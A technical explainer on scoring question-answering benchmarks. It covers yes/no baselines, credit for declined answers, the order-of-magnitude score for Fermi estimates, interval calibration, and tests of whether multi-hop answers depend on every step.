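On a yes/no set, exact match is the same as accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly. Token F1 gives the same figure, because a one-word answer either matches the gold answer or shares no words with it.

In StrategyQA's test set, 46.1% of the 490 questions have the answer "yes", so a program that always answers "no" scores 53.9%. In the StrategyQA paper, a RoBERTa model trained on the dataset's questions and given search results scored 53.6%, slightly less than that baseline. A version first trained on other question sets reached 63.6%, with or without search results. A score in the seventies also needs careful interpretation, since a model that knew half of the answers and guessed the rest at random would average 75%.

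With 490 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points either way, so small differences between systems mean little. In Yoran and colleagues' experiments, a model that read 15 chains of reasoning before answering scored 75.3%, and a majority vote over 15 chains scored 74.1%, a gap of six questions. Comparing the systems question by question is more sensitive than comparing their totals. Suppose that only one of the two systems was right on 60 of the questions, the first on 33 and the second on 27. A fair coin tossed 60 times gives a split at least that uneven about half the time.

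A best-of-several-attempts score is particularly uninformative on yes/no questions. Yoran and colleagues report an oracle score, which counts a question as correct if any of five sampled chains reached the gold answer. It was 94.4% on StrategyQA, compared with an F1 of 68.0 on HotpotQA. But at least one of five independent coin flips would match the right answer 96.9% of the time, so the StrategyQA score is hardly evidence that the model could work out the answers.

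Accuracy can also hide a bias towards one answer. On FEVEROUS, whose claims are true only if every part is true, Yoran and colleagues had the model explain its verdict by listing only the false parts. When the explanations also listed the true parts, the score fell from 69.4 to 66.4. They suspect that repeating several true facts biased the model towards "yes". Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions reveals this bias. The average of the two accuracies is exactly 50% for any system that always gives the same answer.

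### When a model declines to answer

Many prompts allow a model to answer "Unknown". Yoran and colleagues scored an "Unknown" or missing answer as 0.5 on the yes/no and two-choice sets and 0 on the sets with open answers. Random guessing would get about the same scores on average, because a guess is right half the time with two options and almost never when the answer is a name or a number.

The choice can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose system A answers all 100 yes/no questions and gets 62 right, while system B answers 60, gets 45 right and declines the other 40.

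| Credit for declining | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 65 |
| 0 | 62 | 45 |
| declined questions left out | 62% of 100 | 75% of 60 |

The ranking reverses when the credit for declining falls below 0.425. Half credit is the fairer rule here, because B could have earned the same 20 points on average by guessing. Leaving out the declined questions favors B, which may have declined the hardest ones.

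Something close to this happened with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023. When it had to reason over several chains, it gave answers such as "Unknown" or "It depends" to more than 24% of the StrategyQA questions. It scored 62.7%, just ahead of the 62.2% from a majority vote over five chains. If all of the noncommittal answers earned half credit, they contributed about 12 percentage points. Without that credit, the score would have been about 51%, less than always answering "no" would earn. The majority vote ignored chains that ended in "Unknown", so it would have lost much less.

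Half points are impossible when a leaderboard accepts only labels, so for the official StrategyQA test, Yoran and colleagues replaced each missing or "Unknown" answer with a random "yes" or "no". This gives the same score on average as half points but adds noise. If a model declined to answer 24% of the 490 questions, the random labels alone could move its score by about two points in either direction.

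Half credit for declining would make no sense on open answers, because a system that always declined would score 50 on HotpotQA, where one of Yoran and colleagues' working systems scored 50.2 with a search engine. Whichever rule an evaluator adopts, the share of declined questions belongs next to the score. On yes/no sets, the simplest solution is a prompt that requires one of the two answers.

### Why matching words fails for estimates

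The gold answer to the question about a school's weekly water use is 65,016 litres. An estimate of 65,000 litres is accurate enough, but exact match gives it 0.

Token F1 is misleading here because it can score a wrong answer above a nearly correct one. If the gold answer is "65,016 litres", then "65,016,000 litres" shares one of its two words after normalisation and gets an F1 of 0.5, although it is a thousand times too large. "About 65,000 litres" also shares only the word "litres", but gets 0.4 because it is one word longer. The HotpotQA scorer deletes carets and minus signs along with other punctuation, so it would turn both "10^5" and "10^-5" into "105" and count them as identical, though one is ten billion times the other.

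### The order-of-magnitude score

Kalyan and colleagues score estimates by their ratio to the gold answer:

score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)| / 3)

Here A′ is the estimate and A is the gold answer. The score drops by a third of a point for each factor of ten between them. If the gold answer is 5,000, an estimate of 10,000 is off by a factor of 2. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30, and a third of that is 0.10, so the score is 0.90. An estimate of 50,000 scores 0.67, and any estimate off by a factor of 1,000 or more, such as 5,000,000, scores 0. Overestimates and underestimates by the same factor get the same score, so 2,500 also scores 0.90.

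The scoring rule for numerical estimates comes from the Science Olympiad, where an answer of the right order of magnitude earns full points and loses a third of them for each further order of magnitude it is off. Kalyan and colleagues made the rule continuous, so only an exact estimate earns full marks. Liu and colleagues describe the metric as giving full marks to any estimate of the same order of magnitude, which is the Olympiad's rule, but the formula they print deducts a tenth of a point for an estimate that is off by a factor of two.

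Because each error is capped at three orders of magnitude, the mean capped error is exactly three times the difference between 1 and the average score. An average score of 0.50 therefore means a mean capped error of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

The formula needs a positive gold answer, because a ratio to zero has no logarithm. It tests estimation well when the answer could plausibly lie anywhere between a thousand and a trillion, but if everyone knows that the answer is a few dozen, almost any guess scores above 0.8.

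### Units and number formats

A correct estimate in the wrong unit can score 0. The school's 65,016 litres are about 65 cubic metres, and comparing 65 with 65,016 gives an error of three orders of magnitude. Kalyan and colleagues avoid this by converting every output to SI units (metres, kilograms, seconds and so on) before comparing, so a model can answer in whatever unit is natural.

Yoran and colleagues instead told the model the unit of the gold answer for every method they compared. They note that this helps the model. The unit prevents a mismatch and can also reveal part of the strategy, since "litres" rules out an estimate of cost or weight. Their scores are therefore comparable with one another but not quite with scores from studies that supply only the question.

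A newer set of 29 questions from Sentinel (2026), a web project that tests models on Fermi problems, includes the unit with each question. One question asks what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's production of concrete would fill, as a number between 0 and 1. With about 4.1 billion tonnes of cement a year, 300 kilograms of cement per cubic metre of concrete and a canyon of about 4 trillion cubic metres, the answer is about 0.003. A model that wrote "0.3", meaning 0.3%, would be off by a factor of 100 and score only 0.33.

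The program that extracts the number from an answer can also cause errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that an early version of theirs misread some numbers written as a value times a power of ten, so they replaced it and rescored every answer. They could not fix the part of the study in which models revised their estimates after reading each other's, because in 22.5% of the teams a model had been given a number that differed from what its teammate wrote.

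Studies also differ in how they handle responses that contain no number. Yoran and colleagues scored these responses 0. Liu and colleagues repeated the prompt up to ten times until a number appeared, so a model that gave no number at first got extra chances. With their simplest prompt, GPT-4 needed more than one attempt on 41 of the 556 questions. Liu and colleagues call these repeated attempts "hops", which here does not mean reasoning steps.

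### From 0.21 to 0.61 on the real questions

Always answering 1,000 scores 0.22 on the real Fermi test questions. Kalyan and colleagues found this constant by trying values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. It does well because just over half of the gold answers lie between 1 and 1,000,000, the only range in which an answer of 1,000 earns any points.

They also trained a small neural network to predict a number directly from an encoding of the question. It scored 0.32 after training on both the synthetic and the real questions, but only 0.13 after training on the 185 real ones alone. Such a network can learn that some kinds of question have large answers and others small ones. T5, the language model they fine-tuned on the same questions, scored 0.21 when it gave its answer directly. The programs it wrote scored at most 0.04, although most ran without errors.

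In 2021 a constant answer beat the language model, and a score of 0.3 on this test needed no reasoning. The 0.22 applies only to this set of questions, so anyone who tests on a subset or on other Fermi questions has to find the best constant again.

Later models score well above these floors. The highest figure, an average of 0.606 on 557 test questions, comes from Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a May 2026 results page for an unnamed frontier model that received only a prompt and showed its reasoning.

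| System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned (Kalyan and colleagues) | question only | 0.21 |
| Always 1,000 (Kalyan and colleagues) | none | 0.22 |
| Small network (Kalyan and colleagues) | trained on both sets | 0.32 |
| code-davinci-002 (Yoran and colleagues) | web search, unit supplied | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 (Liu and colleagues) | up to ten attempts | 0.40–0.42 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters (Liu and colleagues) | up to ten attempts | 0.44–0.47 |
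| GPT-4 (Liu and colleagues) | up to ten attempts | 0.47–0.50 |
| Unnamed frontier model (Sentinel) | question only | 0.61 |

The rows differ in more than the model. Web search, for instance, doesn't always help on Fermi questions. When Yoran and colleagues added search results for the full question to those for each step, their methods' scores fell by two to four points on the development questions.

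The ranges for Liu and colleagues' models cover prompts with three levels of detail, and the score differences between them are close to the noise. Individual question scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 on 556 questions. GPT-4's gain from 0.466 to 0.500 with the most detailed prompt is no larger than that.

Liu and colleagues also sorted the questions into 252 "standard" ones, with clear and neutral wording, and 304 "specific" ones, and found that all three models did better on the standard questions. But their figures for GPT-4 are inconsistent. With the detailed prompt, it scored 0.568 on the standard questions, 0.499 on the specific ones and 0.500 overall, but the weighted average of the two groups should be about 0.53. The figures for Llama 3 have the same problem. GPT-3.5's scores with the simplest prompt are roughly consistent,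 at 0.442 on standard questions, 0.367 on specific ones and 0.398 overall, so the finding may still hold, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Sentinel's median score was 0.737, so half of the frontier model's estimates were within a factor of about six of the gold answer. The average is lower because a minority of answers scored very badly. The average barely changed with the number of steps in the recorded solution. It was 0.608 for one or two steps, 0.599 for three or four, and 0.602 for five or more, though the last group has only 49 questions. It varied more with the size of the answer, at 0.671 for answers between 1 and 1,000, 0.530 for answers above a billion, and 0.391 for answers below 1. Mix-ups between fractions and percentages and poor knowledge of very small quantities could each explain part of the low score on answers below 1.

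### Checking the gold answers

Sentinel warns that some of the gold answers are wrong, including one that used the wrong physics formula. It asks reviewers to sort low-scoring answers into four groups: the model is wrong, the gold answer is wrong, the question is ambiguous, or the method is sound but the arithmetic or format is wrong. This scheme is sensible for any Fermi test, but the sample should include some high-scoring answers too. Checking only low scores will mostly find corrections that raise the total, and a wrong gold answer can give full marks to a model that makes the same mistake.

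Fortuna and Bertalanič automatically flagged 29 gold answers as possible errors because their 15 models' estimates agreed to within about one order of magnitude but were at least 1.5 orders of magnitude from the gold answer. Four of the 29 questions have answers that anyone can look up, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed.

The same study found that different models' errors on a question were strongly correlated, so this method can flag a correct answer when the models share a misconception. A person therefore needs to check the flagged questions before anyone removes them. Removing the flagged questions lowered the median error of the 15 models only from 1.86 to 1.78 orders of magnitude, so faulty answers are not why these models did badly. Faulty answers matter more for a strong model. If all 29 gold answers were wrong, a perfect solver would lose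 half a point or more on each and finish about 3 to 5 points short of a full score.

### Other ways to count a miss

Instead of using the official score, Fortuna and Bertalanič counted an estimate as correct if it was within half an order of magnitude of the gold answer, or a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For a gold answer of 5,000, that accepts anything from about 1,600 to 15,800. Their main measure was the mean error in orders of magnitude, with each error capped at 5. The worst estimate was wrong by 142 orders of magnitude, and without the cap a few such answers would dominate the mean.

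| Estimate (gold answer 5,000) | Official score | Within half an order? | Error, capped at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | yes | 0.30 |
| 20,000 | 0.80 | no | 0.60 |
| 50,000 | 0.67 | no | 1 |
| 5,000,000 | 0 | no | 3 |
| 50,000,000,000,000 | 0 | no | 5 |

The official score is the same kind of measure with the cap at 3, and changing the cap can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system is exactly right on half of the questions and off by a factor of a million on the rest, while another is always off by a factor of 100. The first system does better on the official score, 0.50 to 0.33. With the error capped at 5, the second has the lower error, 2.0 to 2.5, because a miss by a factor of a million counts as 5 instead of 3.

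The official score is best for comparison with earlier work. The share of answers within half an order of magnitude is a useful addition because it is easier to explain to outsiders and shows whether an average comes from many fair estimates or a mix of excellent and hopeless ones. The averages alone are not enough to convert one measure into another, so evaluators should publish the individual estimates.

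Science Olympiad questions need a small adjustment because their answer keys contain only the power of ten. The key for a true value of 9 × 10¹³ is 10¹³, so a model that gives the exact value appears to be almost an order of magnitude too high. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that this shifts every error on these questions upwards, and they don't compare the models' bias on them with bias on other questions.

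### Fifteen models on the same 529 questions

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and collected about 350 answers to each question from most of them. Depending on the model, 12–34% of single answers were within half an order of magnitude of the gold answer, and 30–63% were off by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did best, with a mean capped error of 1.69 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.87 for each of the two weakest models.

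All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the switch typically came at about two million. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted trend implies a typical estimate of about 1,800 when the true answer is 100, and about 5 billion when it is a trillion. Human judgements of size are similarly biased towards the middle of a range. The models' bias explains only about 17% of the error that a model repeats from one attempt to the next, so correcting for it would not fix the scores.

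The study's main finding is that models repeat their errors. A model that missed a question by two orders of magnitude once usually missed by about the same amount, in the same direction, every time. Differences between questions accounted for about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors, and chance variation between answers to the same question for 9%. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. When models read and revised one another's answers for three rounds, their disagreement shrank by 93% but the shared error stayed the same. Agreement between several runs or several copies of a model is thus poor evidence that an estimate is right.

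Running a model many times on the same questions gives a very stable score, but that score still depends heavily on which questions are in the set. Only adding more questions reduces that uncertainty. The wording of the prompt has a larger effect than repetition. Six of the models ran with two prompts, and the prompt that told them to break the problem into factors and track units lowered the mean capped error by 0.20 orders of magnitude.

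When models listed their factors and a calculator multiplied them, the share of answers more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 51.5% to 66.9%, so arithmetic was not the main problem. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models chose the wrong factors, and that multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than one wrong guess.

Some of the shared error may come from units, because the prompts asked for a single number and had no place for the expected unit. If a question doesn't name a unit and the gold answer is in metres, a model that answers in kilometres will be too low by a factor of 1,000. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no closed or frontier models, switched off extended reasoning and limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Their figures therefore describe small models that answer quickly, and Sentinel's 0.606 is the better guide to what a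 frontier model could do in mid-2026.

### Scoring stated uncertainty

An estimate is more useful with a confidence interval, and good intervals contain the true answer at their stated rate. If a model gives 99% confidence intervals for 500 questions, about 495 should contain the answer. Epstein and colleagues used FermiEval to test this on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and found that the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

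Asking for higher confidence hardly changed how often GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer. They did so 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Wrong answer keys can't explain a shortfall this large. Even if one key in twenty were wrong, a well-calibrated model's 99% intervals would still contain the recorded answer about 94% of the time.

Coverage alone is easy to cheat, because an interval from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ contains every answer in the set. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the Winkler score, for which lower is better. It adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing:

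score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the answer to the interval)

U and L are the upper and lower ends of the interval, here expressed as exponents of ten, and α is the share of intervals allowed to miss the answer, which is 0.01 for a 99% interval. If the recorded answer is 10¹³, an interval from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² has a width of 2 and misses by 1, so it scores 2 + 200 × 1 = 202. An interval from 10⁸ to 10¹⁶ scores 8. At 90% confidence, the first interval would score 22, because the penalty for a miss is ten times smaller.

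The three commercial models scored an average of about 293 on their 99% intervals. About a third of these intervals missed the recorded answer, so the misses must have been off by several powers of ten on average. A few extreme questions probably account for much of that.

Epstein and colleagues then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. On 500 training questions, they measured how far each answer lay outside the model's interval. For 99% confidence, they widened every test interval at both ends by the fifth largest of these distances. Coverage reached about 99%, and the average score fell from 293 to 119. The correction works only if the new questions resemble the training ones, and it widens every interval by the same amount, even for questions that the model could answer precisely.

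Another method built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different powers of ten before choosing one. These intervals contained the answer 85–90% of the time, so the model's internal probabilities implied more uncertainty than the ranges it wrote down. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answering a question uses only part of its own distribution and ignores the tails, which would explain why coverage levels off well below the target.

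Newer models have the same problem. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.2, at different levels of reasoning effort. Their 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but did not significantly improve coverage. Conformal prediction again brought most of the intervals close to 95% coverage. A model's ranges for Fermi estimates therefore need checking against known answers before anyone relies on them.

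## Checking whether a correct answer depended on the steps

Exact match, model judges and the order-of-magnitude score depend only on the final answer. A solver that identifies Isabella of Bourbon's father and then finds where he died gets the same credit as one that recalls "Moulins" from its training. A way of reaching the correct answer that skips one or more of the intended steps is called a shortcut. In their 2026 audit of multi-hop benchmarks, Tao and colleagues distinguish three kinds: recalling the answer, following a shorter path through the text that the annotators did not record, and using a surface cue.

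### Recall, shorter paths and surface cues

A model that recalls an answer doesn't need the passages. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the captain of the Argentine football team who was born in 1987. ChatGPT could name him with or without the passage.

A solver can skip a step when part of the question or text is enough to determine the answer. One HotpotQA question asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded the company Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the solver can answer without using the shipbuilding description.

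A surface cue is a feature of the passages that gives the answer away. Another HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The solver is supposed to learn that the reserve protects bonobos and then that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten supplied paragraphs describes an animal, so the solver can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

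A supporting sentence's position in its paragraph can also be a cue. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, found that the supporting sentences in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA tend to come first in their paragraphs. They then added one or two harmless sentences to each paragraph, such as a remark that a film is nice. In one comparison, exact match fell by 13.4% for a model trained only to answer and by 8.9% for a model also trained to identify the supporting facts.

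### Early evidence from HotpotQA

In 2019 two research groups tested models on HotpotQA that could not combine information from different paragraphs. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, used the language model BERT. Their system read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and estimated how likely it was that the paragraph held no answer. It returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best multi-hop system on the leaderboard scored 69.8. When it saw only five words of each question, starting from the question word, it still scored 52.1.

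People could skip a step as well. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students reached an F1 of 87.4 when they read all ten paragraphs. Others reached 82.1 when they saw the answer paragraph and the eight distractors but not the other gold paragraph.

Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both gold paragraphs. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo question, and 26 had redundant conditions, as in the Kaiser question. Another 8 had only one step, and 4 had faulty answers. Comparison questions were a better test of whether a model used both paragraphs. The one-paragraph model scored close to chance (an F1 of about 55) on the roughly 80% of them that do or may require both.

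Better distractors are one possible remedy for the 35 weak cases. Min and colleagues took 50 search results for each question and used as distractors the eight that their model scored as most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after training on similar distractors. Much of the fall therefore came from the distractors being unfamiliar, and a one-paragraph model could learn new cues. F1 was only 38.4 when the system had to search Wikipedia for its paragraphs, which Min and colleagues attribute largely to the search often missing the gold paragraphs.

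*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested a model that scored each sentence in isolation and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. Finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, so the 57.2% figure somewhat overstates how many questions have a shortcut.

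They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model given the question and options but no passages chose correctly 68.0% of the time, while two models that read the passages scored only 68.8% and 70.0%. The wrong options were names picked at random from the passages, and many were probably the wrong type of answer for the question. Anyone who converts a multi-hop set to multiple choice should run this no-passage baseline first.

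### Measuring disconnected reasoning

These experiments showed that shortcuts existed, but not how much ordinary multi-hop models used them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, devised a test for any model that reports its confidence. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model reaches the answer without using one gold paragraph to select or interpret another. An example is a question about the country that became independent when the Cold War started, to which the answer is India. For a question with two gold paragraphs, the test works as follows:

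1. Remove the paragraph on the Cold War, ask the question, and record the answer and the model's confidence.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the one on India's independence, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer had the higher confidence and score it.

If the model still answers correctly when it sees the two paragraphs only separately, it could have reached the original answer without seeing them together. The share of the original score that remains in this test is the part that disconnected reasoning can explain.

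XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 of those points, leaving 17.5 for combining the paragraphs. A much simpler network from the original HotpotQA paper had almost as many points left after the same subtraction. On a measure that scores both the answer and the choice of supporting paragraphs, XLNet beat the simpler network by 14 points, but only 3 of those came from combining facts. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on an XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. Disconnected reasoning explained nearly all of its score, as expected for a model that cannot combine paragraphs.

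A model that remembers when the Cold War started can connect the two facts properly without the paragraph, but the test will still count its answer as disconnected. This weakness matters more today than it did in 2020.

### The 30-point drop in the MuSiQue paper

The makers of MuSiQue filtered out questions whose later steps a model could answer without the earlier ones. The abstract of their paper reports that a single-hop model has a 30-point drop in F1. The drop is a comparison between datasets, not between two versions of the same questions. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model that could read only one paragraph on equally large samples of three benchmarks, along with two other models that lacked essential information:

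| F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All paragraphs, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question, no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

In the row without the question, a model still gets half of its 2WikiMultiHopQA score. This casts doubt on the conclusion of Ho and colleagues, who made the dataset, that many of its questions require several hops. They based that conclusion on a single-hop BERT, which scored 55.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 8.7 points lower than on HotpotQA. But the older multi-hop model they tested scored only 41.0.

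The MuSiQue questions are also harder for models that can read all the paragraphs, so part of the 30-point drop reflects general difficulty. The best multi-hop model in the MuSiQue paper scored 49.8, and the one-paragraph model reached almost two thirds of that. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it reached three quarters of the best score of 79.8. MuSiQue therefore reduces shortcuts but does not remove them. MuSiQue-Full, which pairs each question with an unanswerable version, comes closer to removing them, with the one-paragraph model scoring 2.3 and the best multi-hop model 34.8.

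Leaving out parts of MuSiQue's construction gives better evidence that it worked. Without the filter for connected steps, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. With an ordinary random split, in which training and test questions could share steps, it scored 85.1. Re-splitting MuSiQue at random, for example to make a larger test set, therefore removes most of its protection against shortcuts.

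### Removing the evidence for one step

Tao and colleagues test dependence more directly. They take a question that a model answers correctly with all the passages, delete the evidence for one step, ask again, and repeat this for every step. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) measures how often a deletion makes the answer wrong. If question *i* has *h*ᵢ pieces of evidence to delete, and *w*ᵢ of those deletions lead to a wrong answer, then

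BNR = the average of *w*ᵢ / *h*ᵢ over all questions that the model answered correctly with the full text.

Suppose a model correctly answers a two-hop question and a four-hop question, and in each case only one deletion makes the answer wrong. The two-hop question contributes 1/2 and the four-hop question 1/4, so BNR is (0.5 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375. Pooling all six deletions would give 2/6, or 0.33, because the longer question would count for more.

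A deletion could also hurt a model's performance by disturbing the text, so Tao and colleagues ran a control that deletes a similar amount of text that no step needs. They audited five benchmarks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, and the table gives the average of the three models in percent.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, one step's evidence deleted | Accuracy, control | BNR |
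|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 790 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 87.3 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | 300 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 81.5 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 300 | 88.6 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 17.0 |
| FalseCoTQA | 300 | 63.8 | 36.3 | 59.9 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 300 | 87.8 | 44.8 | 86.4 | 48.9 |

On the three standard benchmarks, accuracy in the control condition is nearly the same as with the full text, so the losses in accuracy come from the missing evidence. But the losses are small. On HotpotQA, correct answers stayed correct after about five out of six deletions.

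A model with no useful memory that read only the last paragraph of each chain would lose the answer whenever that paragraph was removed, and only then, so its BNR on two-hop chains would be 50%. The rates for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are far lower, so the models often gave the correct answer even without the text that was supposed to contain it. The most likely reason is that the models remembered the answers, and lucky guesses on comparison questions probably contribute. The deletion method may also contribute, because Tao and colleagues removed only the supporting sentences on these two benchmarks but whole paragraphs on MuSiQue.

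FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors are adversarial sets that add false chains of evidence to existing questions. Their rates are higher, but in both sets more than half of the deletions still didn't change a correct answer. Low accuracy doesn't prove that a test is good. Accuracy on FalseCoTQA is 24 points lower than on Plausible Distractors, but its BNR is lower too.

Tao and colleagues found the lowest rates on FRAMES, between 6.6% and 8.1%, on 81 questions that models answered almost perfectly from the full text. FRAMES doesn't record steps, so a model had to infer them and quote a passage for each. Deleting a quoted passage from a long article may leave the same fact elsewhere, which partly explains the low rates.

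### Rebuilding questions so that each step matters

Tao and colleagues also rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions to close off each shortcut. In their worked example, the chain leads from a man to his son, to the manuscript the son wrote, and to the museum that displays it. The rebuilding has four parts:

1. Invented names replace the real ones in the question, the evidence and the answer, so that recall no longer helps. Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum.
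2. Some facts become two facts that are useful only together. The text may say that the manuscript is entry E7 in a catalogue and, separately, that entry E7 is on display at Harbor Museum.
3. Each step gets a competing path that runs all the way to a wrong answer. Evan Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, and West Museum displays it. A solver that merely looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two.
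4. Models write these facts into the existing passages. Automatic checks and a review of the meaning then remove missing facts, ambiguous names and competing paths that would make a second answer correct.

The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full text fell to between 68.5% and 83.5%, depending on the model, so models still answered most of the harder questions correctly. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers exactly matched the endpoint of a planned competing path, which suggests that models followed the wrong path and were not just confused by the rewritten text.

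BNR counts only questions that a model answers correctly, and that set changes in harder versions. Tao and colleagues therefore recalculated both rates on the questions that each model got right in both versions. The increase was still 67 to 70 points.

They also tried the parts separately on 73 questions, with the same three models:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, full text (%) | BNR (%) |
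|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split facts | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, plus competing paths that depart from the question at the tested step or later | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, plus competing paths that depart only at the tested step | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| All of these | 82.8 | 91.3 |

A hypothetical model that reads only the last paragraph would have a BNR of about 41% on this mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions. The BNR on the original questions is well below that, which again suggests recall. The invented names and split facts improve the test by raising the BNR above 41% with hardly any loss of accuracy. The competing paths add about 30 points more, because a model can no longer pick out the only museum or the only author in the text.

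Six older models, including GPT-4o, averaged 19.5% on the full rebuild and 65.5% on the original questions. They often could not tell the competing paths apart. A rebuilt set therefore separates models that score similarly on the original, but a BNR for a weak model would be based on very few questions.

### What the rate does and does not prove

BNR measures whether a correct answer stays correct when evidence is removed, not how the model used the evidence when it was there. A model that follows every step in the passages and relies on memory only when a passage is missing would have as low a BNR as one that never reads the passages. A low rate therefore shows that the benchmark can't distinguish these two kinds of model, but not that the model failed to reason.

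A low rate of changed answers after deletion can also come from gaps in the annotation. If a distractor repeats the deleted fact, the model can still complete every step using the distractor. An evaluator can search the remaining text for the answer to the deleted step before concluding that the model skipped it.

High rates need some caution too. In the rebuilt questions, a complete path to a wrong answer often remains after the deletion, and a model that might otherwise have guessed correctly may follow it. Some failures also come from instability, since 7% to 10% of correct answers on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions became wrong even in the control, compared with 2% to 3% on the originals. Most of Tao and colleagues' rates come from a single run per condition, and the rates depend on the model, the judge and which piece of text counts as evidence.

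For the same reason, BNR means little without accuracy. On 216 long-document questions that Tao and colleagues built in the same way, all three models had a BNR above 96%. But they answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly, so each BNR is based on only about 60 to 90 questions.

An evaluator without time for a full audit can start with two runs that need no annotation, one giving the system the questions without passages and the other giving it a multi-hop set's passages without the question. Deleting evidence is worth the extra work when a paper claims that a system combines facts, because that claim depends on the result.

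### Invented facts as a control for memory

Benchmarks with invented facts prevent models from answering from memory. For CofCA, Wu and colleagues took 300 Wikipedia passages, had a language model replace names and other key phrases, and translated the result into Chinese and back to change the wording. People checked the passages and searched the web to make sure the new facts were not real. GPT-4 then wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage. CofCA uses questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue only as a factual control group, although some later descriptions treat it as a rewritten version of those sets.

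GPT-4 had an exact-match score of 69.9% on the HotpotQA questions in the control group and 53.1% on CofCA's two-hop questions. That gap of 17 points is too large an estimate of the effect of memory, since the two sets contain different questions by different writers. Wu and colleagues also rewrote 300 HotpotQA passages in stages, which gives a fairer comparison:

| Exact match (%) | HotpotQA | After replacing names and phrases | After paraphrasing too |
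|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.4 | 71.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-4 | 71.4 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6 | 60.7 | 57.9 |

Across the six models tested, replacing names and phrases lowered scores by 4 to 8 points, and paraphrasing lowered them by another 2 to 3. Some of the loss may come from clumsy rewriting, so memory probably contributed at most about 10 points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones know more.

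Invented facts keep a model from answering from memory, but it can still use the other shortcuts. Wu and colleagues asked each model CofCA's two-hop questions and also asked each step separately. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the full questions correctly, but got at least one step wrong in about a fifth of these. GPT-3.5 answered 31.0% correctly and got a step wrong in more than half of these (17.7 percentage points). Exact match inflates these shares because it counts a correct step as wrong if the wording differs. Still, a model that names the right city but can't name the person who links the question to it has probably used a cue in the passage.

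*SynthWorlds* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, with matched questions about the real world and an invented counterpart. Its main finding is that models do better on the real version even when they can search or read the relevant pages. Kabra and colleagues measured the gap for small models that had to search for evidence and found 7.8 F1 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 7.0 for Phi-4-mini and 4.8 for Llama-3.2-3B.

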